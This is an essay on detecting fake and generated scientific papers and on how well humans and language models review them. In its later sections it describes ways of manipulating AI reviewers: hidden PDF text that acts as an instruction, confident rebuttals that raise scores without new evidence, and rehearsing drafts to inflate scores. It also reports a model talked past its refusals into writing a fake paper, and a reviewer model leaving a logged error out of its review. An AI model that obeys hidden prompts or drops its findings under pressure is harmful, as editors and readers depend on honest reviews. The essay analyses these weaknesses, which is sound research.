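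Labbé and colleagues measured an average distance of 0.62 between SCIgen's papers and genuine computer-science papers, far more than they would expect between human authors in the same field. They also had a program group the texts into a tree by distance, joining the closest first, and the SCIgen papers formed their own branch. The separation was clear, though they used only 12 papers of each kind.

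Labbé and colleagues also found a kind of generated text that the method could not recognise. They tested it on two texts from a Markov chain, a program that picks each word according to how often it followed the preceding words in a collection of real text. The chain was trained on President Obama's State of the Union addresses, and its output was gibberish that any reader would notice, including the line "extend tax credits to drink, honey". The method still grouped the output with the genuine speeches because it had the same vocabulary. The method recognises SCIgen by its words, so it fails against any generator that takes its vocabulary from the texts it imitates.

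### The search for SCIgen papers

Labbé first used SCIgen to show how easily fake papers could distort citation counts. In April 2010 he generated 102 papers, attributed them to an invented scientist, Ike Antkare, and got Google Scholar to index them. Antkare reached an h-index of 94, meaning 94 of his papers had at least 94 citations each, and became the 21st most cited scientist in the world.

Labbé then looked for fakes in the databases that publishers sell to libraries. He and Dominique Labbé described the method in *Duplicate and fake publications in the scientific literature* (2012). Shortly before it appeared, he reported 85 fake papers to the IEEE, a large publisher of engineering research, and in December 2013 he reported another batch. By February 2014, the IEEE was removing more than 100 papers and Springer 16, according to Scientific American's *Publishers Withdraw More than 120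 Gibberish Science and Engineering Papers*. The stated aim in one abstract was to disprove that "spreadsheets can be made knowledge-based, empathic, and compact". The papers came from more than 30 conference proceedings published between 2008 and 2013.

Springer confirmed that its proceedings had gone through peer review, while the IEEE would not say whether its conferences were supposed to review the papers. The total is a minimum, because Labbé could not download every paper in the databases automatically.

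Nobody knows how many of these papers were hoaxes. Most of the named authors had Chinese affiliations, and few answered Labbé's emails. One said he had submitted his paper to test the conference, but did not reply to further questions. Another told *Nature* that he first heard of his supposed paper when the organisers contacted his university. Labbé's method could identify the program that wrote a paper, but not who had submitted it or why.

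In March 2015 Springer released a free program called SciDetect, which Labbé's doctoral student Tien Nguyen developed. According to Springer's announcement, *SciDetect discovers fake scientific papers* (2015), the program compares a document with known fakes from SCIgen, Mathgen and a physics version, and reports whether all or part of it looks generated. Users can adjust the thresholds. Springer ran it on papers before production, as an extra check after peer review. The announcement gives the number of SCIgen papers that Springer had published as 18, not 16.

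SCIgen papers continued to appear. In 2021, Retraction Watch reported that IOP Publishing was retracting five papers because of "clear evidence" that a computer had generated them. IOP had published them from 2018 to 2020 in one of its conference series. One was called "Neural Networks Considered Harmful". Others, apparently from Mathgen, had titles that should have alerted any mathematician, such as "Newton Categories for a Solvable Element". An outside whistleblower told IOP about the papers. SciDetect had been free for about six years by then, so most likely nobody ran it or any similar tool on them.

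Other researchers have searched for SCIgen's stock sentences instead of comparing whole papers. In *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature*, Cabanac and Labbé (2021) searched the scientific literature as a whole for papers generated from a grammar. Cabanac also runs the Problematic Paper Screener, a public website that lists suspect papers. In June 2026, its page *Fingerprints used to Screen the Scientific Literature* listed 257 phrases for detecting SCIgen papers, including "operator error alone cannot account for these results", which retrieved 85 papers.

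Detecting Mathgen papers takes more fingerprints, 5,737 of them, because mathematicians also use its stock phrases in genuine papers. "This is trivial." isn't suspicious on its own, so the Screener looks for combinations, such as "This is trivial.", "This is straightforward." and "This is simple." in the same paper.

### Paper mills and tortured phrases

Paper mills need papers that look like ordinary research, so nonsense is useless to them. A typical paper might report a routine cancer-gene experiment that nobody carried out. No single grammar generates these papers, but many suspect papers have another kind of signature.

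*Flagging suspect publications and crowdsourcing post-publication reassessments* introduced the name "tortured phrases" for strange wording used in place of an established term, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence". Other examples are "profound learning" for "deep learning", "bosom peril" for "breast cancer" and "kidney disappointment" for "kidney failure". They look like the work of software that replaces words with synonyms, which would help a cheat get copied text past a plagiarism checker. Such software replaces "deep" with "profound" even in a fixed term like "deep learning".

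The Problematic Paper Screener had 6,545 fingerprints for tortured phrases in June 2026. Readers report new examples and the site's administrators add the ones that seem unlikely to flag honest papers, so the Screener can find only phrases that somebody has already noticed. According to The Conversation's *Problematic Paper Screener* (2025), the site searches 130 million papers every week. By then it had found nearly 19,000 papers with at least five tortured phrases each, and more than 280 papers generated by SCIgen.

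Requiring five phrases is sensible, because one phrase alone does not prove that a paper is fraudulent. The fingerprint that retrieves the most papers, 38,686, is "surface region" in a paper that also contains "surface area", and a chemist may have good reason to use both terms. The searches also make errors. In *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*, Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues compared the Screener with a separate program they wrote, which reads the text of each article directly, on papers from the publisher Hindawi. Of the 200 results they checked first, 48 were false alarms by the Screener, which they traced to the database's indexing and the Screener's queries. In another 52, their own program had missed a phrase. In the remaining 100, both tools had correctly found a listed phrase.

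Retractions are better evidence that the flagged papers have real problems. According to Problematic Paper Screener's *Retraction Rate of the Tortured Articles*, updated in September 2026, Hindawi had retracted 759 of its 857 flagged papers (89%), IOP Publishing 335 of 438 (76%) and Frontiers 72 of 133 (54%). Publishers may have retracted some of these papers for other reasons. A few publishers have a rate of 0% only because they do not record retractions in the shared database the Screener uses.

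Many publishers now use these fingerprints. Problematic Paper Screener's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists Elsevier, Springer Nature, Wiley, the IEEE and others as users, some of whom also screen new manuscripts. This will stop cheats who paraphrase carelessly, but others can avoid tortured phrases by using an LLM, which will use standard terms such as "deep learning".

A newer approach is to train a classifier on known paper-mill products so that it learns which features distinguish them. *One in three Chinese cancer papers flagged as paper mill publications* (China Medical News, 2026) describes a *BMJ* study in which such a model flagged 261,245 of 2.7 million cancer research papers, nearly 10%. The model is still a signature detector, because it measures how closely a paper's text resembles that of paper-mill products. How many of the flagged papers are fraudulent depends on the model's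 error rate.

### Why language models leave no fixed signature

An LLM writes without templates. Like the Markov chain that imitated Obama, it repeatedly calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text, based on what has been written so far, and picks one, usually with some randomness. But an LLM can take thousands of preceding words into account rather than a few, so its sentences make sense together. Two requests for the same paper usually produce different texts, and neither need be close to any known fake. Counting the distinct words in a text does not identify it as an LLM's work either, because the LLM learned its vocabulary from real writing.

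LLMs overuse certain words, such as "intricate", "meticulous" and "commendable". Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Have Thoroughly Infiltrated Scientific Publishing* describes how the librarian Andrew Gray searched scientific papers for such words. He estimated that at least 60,000 papers in a single year, slightly more than 1% of the total, may have involved an LLM. A sudden rise in these words across a whole literature can suggest LLM use, but the words can't identify individual papers, because plenty of people write "meticulous" without help. The overused words also differ between models, and an author can edit them out.

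Commercial detectors look for subtler patterns. Pangram's detector rarely flags fully human-written reviews as AI-generated, but it is much less reliable when someone has disguised the AI text. Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that journals and conferences usually lack tools that reliably detect AI-written papers. LLM text contains a reliable marker only if someone plants one, as conference organisers have done with canary phrases to catch reviewers who use LLMs.

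The more basic difficulty is that AI-written text is not evidence of a fake. SCIgen's signature proves that a paper is fake because nobody with a real experiment to report would use SCIgen, but honest scientists often use LLMs. *Scientists Increasingly Using AI to Help Write Papers* cites a 2025 *Nature* survey in which 57% of scientists said they had sought writing help from AI in the previous two years. AI-text detectors are better suited to venues that restrict AI writing itself. NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, required submissions to its position-paper track to be substantially human-written, with AI used only for copy-editing and similar changes. Even a perfect detector could show only that a paper had broken this rule, not that anything in it was false.

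### What a 1% false positive rate does

Detectors also make mistakes, and these matter more when fakes are rare. Suppose a journal receives 10,000 submissions, of which 2% are fake. *Fake papers abound in the literature* (2025) gives this share as the publishers' own estimate for most journals. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine papers (its false positive rate). The detector's two rates are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

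Of 10,000 papers, 200 are fake and 9,800 are sound. The detector flags 180 of the fakes and 98 of the sound papers. The editor therefore has 278 flagged papers, of which 35% are sound, even though the detector passes 99% of sound papers.

The result depends heavily on how many papers are fake, which nobody knows. ISMPP (2026), a society for medical publication professionals, reports a study of more than 5 million papers, of which about 30,000 (0.6%) had a retraction notice or showed signs of coming from a paper mill. The cancer study's figure of 10% is much higher. The table gives the results for the same detector and 10,000 submissions.

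| Share of submissions that are fake | Fakes caught | Sound papers flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 54 | 99 | 65% |
| 2% | 180 | 98 | 35% |
| 10% | 900 | 90 | 9% |

The cancer study's conclusion also depends on its model's false positive rate. If the rate was 1%, at most about 27,000 of the 261,245 flagged papers were sound, and the conclusion hardly changes. If it was 5%, roughly half were sound.

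AI-text detectors do worse, because they also flag papers by honest authors who used an LLM to write. If one in five of the 9,800 sound papers contains enough machine-written text to count as AI-written, a perfect detector would flag 1,960 sound papers and at most the 200 fakes.

Editors can tolerate false positives if a person can settle each case quickly. If a tool flags a paper as SCIgen output, reading one paragraph is enough to check. If it flags a paper for resembling paper-mill work, the editor may have to ask for the raw data. An honest author accused of using AI has no simple way to disprove it.

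### Looking up the references

References are among the easiest claims in a paper to check, because a cited article should appear in the journal issue given, with the same title and authors. LLMs often invent references that look right, and authors who paste them in without checking leave errors that anyone with a library catalogue can find. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes how a colleague of Jessica Waite, a hospital librarian in England, could not find two references from a paper about bowel surgery and mental health. Waite looked in the journal issues where they should have been and found different articles there.

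Reviewers rarely check whether the works a paper cites exist. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, counted at least 100 invented citations in 51 papers that NeurIPS had accepted in 2025, or about two per paper, which is easy to miss in a long bibliography. A letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026 reported an audit of nearly 2.5 million papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. According to infoDOCKET's *One in 277 PubMed-Indexed Papers In 2026 Shows Fabricated References, Says Analysis* (2026), fabricated citations had increased twelvefold in two years, and about one in 277 papers published in the first seven weeks of 2026 cited at least one work that did not exist.

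Reference checkers also produce false positives, and the risk grows with the length of the bibliography. A real book may be missing from the database, or the author may have misspelt a title. If a program wrongly reports 1% of real references as missing, a sound paper with 40 references has a one in three chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33). In 10,000 papers, it would flag about 3,300 sound ones, compared with 36 containing invented references at the *Lancet* rate. ICLR's human check of each flagged paper therefore seems to have been essential. A person can usually settle such a case in minutes by searching for the title, and the result is evidence that the author can see and answer.

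An invented reference shows that the author let a program write part of the bibliography and did not check it, but the experiment may still be real. Real references don't guarantee that a paper is sound either, since the references in Sokal's hoax were all genuine. The Problematic Paper Screener's *'Feet of Clay' Detector* checks the reliability of cited works by flagging papers that cite retracted works or works with an official expression of concern. It cannot establish whether a source supports the sentence that cites it, which requires someone, or a capable model, to read both.

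### Two manuscripts for IEEE Access

*記者用AI產出兩篇科學稿，IEEE期刊預檢發現引用問題* (林, 2026) describes an October 2026 test that compared two AI-written papers, one about research that never happened and one about research that an AI system had carried out. Benjamin Skuse, a reporter for the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, sent both to the journal *IEEE Access* with the consent of the IEEE and the journal's executive editor, Jenny Mahoney.

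Skuse made the first manuscript with the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. He chose a subject he knew, optical solitons (light pulses that keep their shape as they travel), and had the chatbots write the abstract, methods, figures and references piece by piece. Mahoney ran the manuscript through the journal's integrity tools. STM Integrity Hub, a screening service that publishers share, flagged 12 references as invented, and a tool from Molecular Connections could not verify 24. The counts may differ partly because a tool can fail to find a reference that exists.

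Skuse also showed the first manuscript to Gaetano Assanto, a soliton researcher in Rome whom he had worked with before. Assanto thought it looked professional, but found too many abbreviations in the abstract and doubted some of the physics. So an expert could also find fault with the content, though he needed years of training to do so, unlike the reference tools.

The second manuscript came from FARS, a system from the company Analemma whose AI agents propose a study, run computational experiments and write up the results. Skuse gave it a similar topic, then deleted the statement that an automated system did the work and put his own name on the paper. The integrity tools found no invented references. Mahoney said her team would still have refused the paper because it relied heavily on preprints that nobody had peer-reviewed. She also noticed meaningless labels and other oddities in the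 charts, which the tools had not flagged.

This is only limited evidence that human judgement succeeded where software failed. Mahoney knew that both manuscripts were part of a test, so she had more reason to look closely than an editor with a hundred ordinary submissions. Her objection to the number of preprints cited would also apply to many honest papers in fast-moving fields. The strange charts were better evidence of a problem with this particular paper, but a more careful author could have corrected them before submission. Nobody has independently verified the computations that FARS ran, so it is still unclear whether the paper's results were right.

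## How many errors human reviewers and models find

Most of the hoaxers did not know who had read their papers, or whether anyone had, so their results show little about how well reviewers read. Planted-error experiments measure this directly. Researchers write a known number of mistakes into a real paper, send it to reviewers they have chosen, and count the mistakes that each report mentions.

### Human reviewers

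Medical journals have run experiments of this kind since the 1990s. For one of them, the *BMJ* recruited 607 of its reviewers, and *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analyses which errors they found. The researchers put nine major and five minor errors into each of three articles that had already passed peer review, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about peer review and predatory publishers. Between 418 and 522 reviewers reported on each article. They found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, depending on the article, or about 30%.

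Reviewers differed a lot. If they had all been equally likely to find each error, the standard deviation (a measure of spread) would have been about 1.4 errors. It was 1.9 for the article on which they found an average of 2.58 errors, so some reviewers were clearly more skilled or careful than others. But in several experiments of this kind at the *BMJ*, no reviewer found every error.

The reviewers were better at rejecting flawed papers than at finding the errors in them. The researchers had randomly divided them into three groups and given two groups a short training course. In the next test, the untrained group found an average of only 2.13 of the nine major errors, yet 76% recommended rejection. One serious flaw is enough to justify rejecting a paper, and a reviewer who misses most of the nine will usually still find one. But the 76% may overstate how well the reviewers judged the papers,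 because they saw only altered papers and nobody knows how many of them would have rejected the originals too.

A real paper is more likely to have one fatal flaw than nine. If each reviewer independently has a 30% chance of finding it, two reviewers will both miss it 49% of the time (0.7²), and three will all miss it 34% of the time (0.7³).

Training helped a little. The two trained groups found 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, and 92% and 84% of their reviewers recommended rejection. Six months later the benefit had disappeared.

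### Language models

Researchers now run the same experiment on LLMs, and on a larger scale because a program can plant the errors too. *FLAWS* (2025) describes 713 pairs of a published paper and an error that an LLM wrote into it to invalidate one of its main claims. The models listed the passages where they suspected the error. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, included the right passage among its top ten guesses in 39.1% of cases.

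*ProReviewer* (2026) reports a test that was harder in one respect, because the program had to mention the error in an ordinary review. The test used 115 papers, each with one altered finding, result or conclusion. Three existing AI reviewers, all running on a large open model, found between 15% and 21% of the errors. ProReviewer, a much smaller model trained for the task, found 27%. Most of the errors it missed involved inconsistent numbers or reversed cause and effect. It sometimes recorded an error in its working log but left it out of the review.

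These rates are close to the 30% at the *BMJ*, but they don't show that people and models are equally good, because the share of errors a reviewer finds depends on how hard the researchers make them. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), researchers listed 62 kinds of error in experimental psychology, from faulty statistics to conclusions that reach too far, and planted ten errors in each of ten papers. The models found the first batch so easily that the test could not tell them apart. To make the errors harder, the researchers deleted text as well as altering it, so that a reviewer had to notice that something was missing. The same models would have scored near 100% on the first batch and lower on its replacement. A fair comparison would give the same altered papers to people and models, but these benchmarks test only models.

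A program can also raise its score by reporting as many errors as it can. With ten guesses per paper, GPT-5 could be wrong nine times and still get credit for one correct guess. To measure this, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve AI reviewers on both clean and altered copies of 30 recent preprints, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. The altered copies contained 357 planted errors of four types (mathematical, numerical, citation and general) and three levels of severity.

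One of the twelve was their own system, SKEPTHICAL, which checks a manuscript's content during the review by retrieving the papers it cites, testing its mathematics with algebra software and recomputing its numbers with code. SKEPTHICAL was better at detecting citation errors in astrophysics, but in machine learning it did no better than the best single LLM, probably because the models had already learned that literature. Looking things up seems to help most on subjects a model has learned little about.

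*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* notes that different LLMs catch surprisingly different errors, so an editor could also find more of them by pooling reports from several models. Someone would then have to check a longer list of complaints, some of them false.

### The case that models review better

Finding errors is only part of reviewing, and the strongest evidence that models now do the whole job better than human reviewers comes from King and Worthington of Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science. They used reviews from rapidPeer, a service of their institute that pays outside experts to comment on scholars' drafts before they are submitted to a journal. Specialists in the field choose the reviewers, who must read the whole manuscript and write at least a page and a half of constructive advice. Few journals offer such good conditions. Of 74 authors who answered a survey,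 65 rated the quality of their review as high or very high.

The sample contained all 124 eligible drafts from 2019 to 2026. Ten had two human reviews and the rest had one, for a total of 134. King and Worthington had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 review each manuscript under two conditions. In the first, it received only the manuscript and rapidPeer's standard instructions to reviewers. In the second, it had a custom prompt and could search the web, which it did about twelve times per review.

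OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, judged each pair of reviews. It saw every pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*). The AI review won 132 of the 134 comparisons, and the other two had no consistent winner (EconoTimes, 2026, *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons*). One figure in the paper seems to show 134 wins out of 134, a small discrepancy that King and Worthington don't explain. Their own page shows the AI review ranking higher in at least 87% of pairs, overall and on each of seven aspects such as methods, framing and sources.

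#### Checks against a biased judge

An AI judge may favor text written by an AI, or long, fluent reviews that say little about the manuscript. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, reports that the AI reviews kept their lead after King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, and also when they compared only reviews of similar length. GPT-5.5 first judged the reviews without the manuscript, and when it was given the manuscript too, it still chose the AI review in at least 132 pairs.

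Three former editors of leading journals also each judged ten random pairs of reviews, not knowing that a model had written one review in every pair. They chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments, so the preference for AI reviews is not limited to AI judges. But the editors had not read the manuscripts, so they could judge whether a criticism sounded useful but not whether it was true, or whether both reviewers had missed a more serious problem.

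King and Worthington's most persuasive check was of accuracy, which is less a matter of taste. They compared claims in the reviews with the manuscript and counted a claim as wrong if the manuscript contained evidence against it. For the AI reviews written without web access, 57 of 1,039 assessments (5.5%) recorded a wrong claim, compared with 152 of 956 (15.9%) for the human reviews. They also found no invented sources in the AI reviews. Claims that nobody could verify from the manuscript did not count as wrong, so the true error rates may be higher for both.

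#### What the comparison leaves out

King and Worthington did not measure whether authors improved their papers more after an AI review than after a human one, or test editors' decisions about what to publish. rapidPeer tells its reviewers not to dwell on whether a paper suits a particular journal, so the experiment measured advice to authors. Turner points out that the other half of a reviewer's job is helping editors choose papers.

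The audit shows that the model's criticisms were more often right. But a review can make very few false claims and still miss the mistake that invalidates the paper. Because no one knew how many errors the manuscripts contained, the audit cannot show what share of them either reviewer found.

The sociologist Hendrik Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, collects objections from several critics, who say that the manuscripts were almost all quantitative, that a language model drew up the criteria for comparing the reviews, and that the former editors may not have been experts in the fields concerned. Dolan, however, says the criteria were rapidPeer's own areas of evaluation, and that the judge picked those that applied to each manuscript. If so, the objection about the criteria is much weaker. The other two are good reasons not to extend the result to the humanities or to highly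 specialised work. Erz uses LLMs to check his own papers and thinks they are excellent at it.

King directs the institute that created rapidPeer, and he and Worthington disclose this as a conflict of interest. The conflict seems unlikely to have produced the result, since rapidPeer's reviewers did worse in the comparison.

### Comparisons that point the other way

Two other comparisons from 2026, both cited by King and Worthington, disagree. For 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two editors rated reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which reviews came from a model. They scored the reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human reviews on five of seven criteria.

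Part of the disagreement in this literature comes from the age of the models. *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers* (Moshirfar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested two models from 2024, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, on 300 manuscripts submitted to three ophthalmology journals. Human reviewers recommended rejecting 73% of the manuscripts, while each model recommended rejecting 2%. The models were hardly more critical of the manuscripts that the editor later rejected than of those he accepted. Their advice also varied little between manuscripts, and three-quarters of ChatGPT's reviews mentioned "novelty". In one case, the human reviewers recommended rejecting a manuscript on a new surgical technique, largely because the technique added cost without a clear advantage, while the models recommended accepting it.

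Those models are now outdated, but GPT-5, which came out a year after ChatGPT-4o, was still far more lenient than the conference itself in the test by Verma and colleagues. A model can therefore write a good list of criticisms and still give a useless recommendation.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human reviewer did, but their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported. The higher number of errors seems to contradict King and Worthington, perhaps because they compared the AI with all of their human reviewers, and the best reviewer of a paper probably makes fewer mistakes than the average one.

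According to the scientists' ratings, a single AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points that a given human reviewer had raised, compared with 25.8% for a second human. About a quarter of the AI's points resembled nothing in the human reviews. Adding an AI reviewer therefore gives an editor about as much agreement as adding another person, plus some points the human reviewers didn't make.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports that AI reviews contain more of the concerns raised by human reviewers than any individual human review does, but that this advantage largely disappears after controlling for review length. GPT, the model tested, was better at matching the concerns that reviewers considered essential than the minor ones. But it also raised many concerns that no human reviewer had raised, and somebody has to check each of those.

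#### AI reviews at AAAI-26

The largest trial of AI peer review under real conditions took place at the AAAI-26 conference. The system ran GPT-5 through several stages, with tools for searching the web and running code, and reviewed every paper in less than a day. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports on a survey of authors, reviewers and chairs with 5,834 responses. Respondents preferred the AI reviews to the human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy and suggestions for further research, but complained that the system misread some equations and tables, had trouble telling serious problems from minor ones, and wrote too much.

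In Verma's figures for reviewers and chairs, about one in seven said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, and more than half said it had not. Roughly half agreed that the AI had found problems that human reviewers would have missed. The survey was optional, so people with strong opinions may have answered more often. It is good evidence that researchers find AI reviews useful, but it can't measure how many errors both they and the system missed.

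### An election that never took place

Nearly all of these experiments used honest papers. The planted errors were in real research, and the scholars who sent their drafts to rapidPeer wanted advice and had little reason to deceive a service that publishes nothing. AAAI-26 may have received some fraudulent papers, but its survey did not separate them out. The evidence therefore covers finding mistakes in honest work, which is a different task from recognising fabricated work.

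The tasks differ because a planted error usually clashes with the rest of the paper, while someone who invents a whole study can make every part of it agree. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which describes another benchmark, calls its planted errors contradictions. A program inserts them into manuscripts, and the rest of each manuscript still shows what the true version should be. An AI reviewer with web access can't look the errors up because they exist only in the altered copy.

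*The New Age of Academic Fraud* (September 2026), by the economic historian Mark Koyama, describes a submission to the journal *Explorations in Economic History*. The paper asked whether the growth of the textile industry had increased votes for the radical left in the Ottoman constitutional elections of 1918. It had a reasonable question and a recognisable method for separating cause from coincidence. Koyama was about to send it to specialists in Ottoman history when he began to wonder whether the Ottoman Empire had held elections in 1918 or had a constitutional assembly. There had been no such elections and no such assembly.

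Koyama then gave the paper to Claude and asked whether the author had merely got the date wrong, since there had been an Ottoman election in 1919. Claude noticed that every statistical model in the paper adjusted for distance to Petrograd, distance to Moscow and the share of people who spoke Slavic languages. Those variables make sense for Russia, which elected a constituent assembly in late 1917, and the paper was a study of Russia with the country changed.

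Claude found further signs of this in the text. The paper's political parties never existed in the Ottoman Empire, and no Ottoman election used proportional representation, the voting system that the paper described. Some of the regions that supposedly voted had belonged to Greece for years. The paper dated the rise of industry from the emancipation of the serfs. A map showed latitudes of 62.5 degrees, far north of modern Turkey.

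With Claude's help, Koyama also found the source, a 2025 article by Castañeda Dower and Markevich in the *Journal of Comparative Economics* about industrialisation and the Russian Revolution. The fake copied the article's statistical results but reworded its text, so a simple plagiarism check might have passed it. Because the results came from genuine research, a test for invented data would probably have found nothing wrong.

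The bibliography would also have passed a check. Koyama expected invented references, but almost all of the cited papers were real and recent, though only two were relevant to the argument. Claude suggested that the author might be selling citations, which would explain a fake paper written mainly to cite other people's work. That is plausible, but it is a guess.

Koyama's knowledge of history and Claude's speed worked well together here, but the case doesn't show that an AI reviewer would have caught the fake without help. Koyama already suspected the paper when he asked Claude about it, and his question pointed to the problem. He also chose to write about this submission because it was outlandish, and editors can't write about fakes they don't notice.

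### Nonsense that a model recognised

In another test, nobody told the model what to suspect. *I asked Claude to write a fake scientific paper* (2026) describes how Turner persuaded Claude Opus 4.6, after a few refusals, to write an absurd paper in the style of the NeurIPS conference. Its central claim was that a program could work out how proteins fold from which genes are active in a cell. Gene activity indicates how much of a protein the cell is making, but not how the protein folds. The paper had professional-looking charts, a theorem and 35 real references.

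Turner then opened a new session with the same model and asked for a detailed review. The review gave the paper 2 out of 10 and recommended a strong reject. It explained why the biological premise was false and where the theorem's proof failed. It also reported that three studies cited as independent confirmation had not tested the claim, and that the link to the paper's code did not work.

Some of the criticisms concerned the data. The review objected that the invented method beat every rival by a comfortable margin with no measure of uncertainty, and called the drops in performance when parts of the method were removed "suspiciously uniform". So a model can sometimes notice that numbers look too neat to be real. But this was one trial on one ridiculous paper, with no sound paper for comparison. It is much weaker evidence than BadScientist, an experiment in which LLMs reviewed a collection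 of papers that a program had invented.

Turner's nonsense and the Ottoman paper also contradicted facts that anyone can look up, a mistake that a careful fraud would avoid. An author who wrote about a real election would give neither an editor nor a model that kind of clue.

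## How the attack surface changes when a model reads the paper

What a more careful fraud could achieve depends on the attack surface of peer review, the set of points where a deceptive author can influence the verdict.

With human reviewers, the author controls the text, the figures and data, and the references. Many journals also let authors suggest reviewers, and authors can argue with the reviews once they arrive. Unless the venue hides the authors' identities, their names and affiliations may sway a reviewer too. A model changes some of these points more than others:

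| What the author controls | Effect on a human reviewer | Effect on a model |
|---|---|---|
| Visible text | Can make weak work look sound | The same, and the author can test drafts on a model first |
| Text that people can't see | None | May change the review |
| Figures and data | Reviewers take them on trust | The same, if the numbers are consistent |
| References | Reviewers seldom look them up | A model can look them up, but may believe planted sources |
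| Names and affiliations | Prestige helps | Prestige helps |
| Replies to the reviews | Can change a reviewer's mind | Can raise the score without new evidence |
| Suggested reviewers | May be friends or invented people | None, if the venue runs the model |

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI reviews science*, tested several of these points on 100 papers from ICLR 2025, with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 as reviewers. Telling the models that a paper came from a leading laboratory raised its score by an average of 0.25 on a ten-point scale, while naming a lesser-known institution lowered it by 0.72. Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, also found that models favour authors from highly ranked institutions. Human reviewers have the same bias (*Prestige over merit*, 2025), so this isn't a new weakness. Hiding the authors' names helps with both human and model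 reviewers, although a model with web access might find a preprint that shows them.

Wang and colleagues then answered each AI review with a confident reply that contained no new evidence. Scores rose by an average of 0.53, and none fell. They did not try the same replies on human reviewers, who may also raise their scores when an author sounds confident.

### Text that only a model reads

A PDF can contain text that people don't notice, such as white letters on a white page. A program that extracts the text for a model will usually include it, and the model may treat it as an instruction. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), a benchmark of recent models, found that such hidden prompts can still manipulate their reviews. The older hoaxers had no equivalent, because a human reviewer could see everything they wrote.

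### Rehearsing against the reviewer

Bohannon had to submit his paper and wait weeks for each journal's decision. An author who expects a model to review a paper can run a draft through a similar model, read the objections, revise and try again the same afternoon, without anyone at the venue knowing.

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) gave an LLM 60 papers from ICLR 2026, each with an AI review, and told it to rewrite each paper once for a higher score. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 on a ten-point scale without any new experiments, for about $0.25 per paper.

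In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025, since updated with 2026 models) also had an LLM revise low-scoring papers in response to AI reviews. The average score GPT-5.5 gave the human-written papers rose from 4.99 to 5.29. Some of that gain may be due to chance, because Li and colleagues chose papers that had scored badly. If scores vary from one review to the next, a paper with an unusually low score will tend to do better the second time even if nobody changes it.

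To check whether the revisions were real improvements, they took objections that had disappeared from the second round of reviews, left out those that rewriting could not fix, and had two people compare both versions of each paper. The revisions had dealt with 81 of the remaining 174 objections. The problems behind the other 93 were still there.

Rehearsal did not always help. Some human-written papers about the failures and risks of AI systems still scored poorly after several revisions, and GPT-5.5's average score for them fell from 5.00 to 4.75.

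A lucky score in rehearsal won't carry over to the real review, but a model's lasting preferences will, and so will the author's fixes to any contradictions. A model asked to look for inconsistencies in the Ottoman paper before submission would probably have mentioned the distance to Petrograd. Honest authors can catch their own mistakes in the same way, so venues would have little reason to forbid rehearsal even if they could detect it.

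### Mistakes that coincide

Authors don't need to know which model will review their paper if different models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random picks. Wrong answers matched even more often between more accurate models, including those from different companies.

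*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting. On 568 questions about future events, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. But Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, warns that models can fail together simply because some questions are hard. This matters a lot in forecasting, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

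Baumann and colleagues found that review scores from GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a correlation of 0.49 on their 60 papers. Across all ICLR 2026 papers, the correlation between the scores of two human reviewers of the same paper was only 0.18.

A little algebra shows why this matters. Suppose that each of M reviewers gives a paper the score it deserves plus an error. The errors average out at zero over many papers and have a variance of σ² (the average squared error), and any two reviewers' errors have a correlation of ρ. To get the variance of the average score, add up the M variances and the M(M − 1) shared terms of ρσ² each, then divide by M². The result simplifies to:

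```
variance of the average = σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ) / M)
```

With three reviewers and the two correlations from ICLR, this gives:

```
ρ = 0.18:   σ² (0.18 + 0.82 / 3) ≈ 0.45 σ²
ρ = 0.49:   σ² (0.49 + 0.51 / 3) = 0.66 σ²
```

The average of three fully independent reviews would have a variance of 0.33σ². The second term in the formula shrinks as reviewers are added, because one reviewer's harshness tends to cancel out another's generosity. The first term, ρσ², doesn't change. If every model overrates a certain kind of paper by a point, their average score is also a point too high. With a correlation of 0.49, the average of even a thousand model reviews would have a variance of about 0.49σ², more than that of three human reviews.

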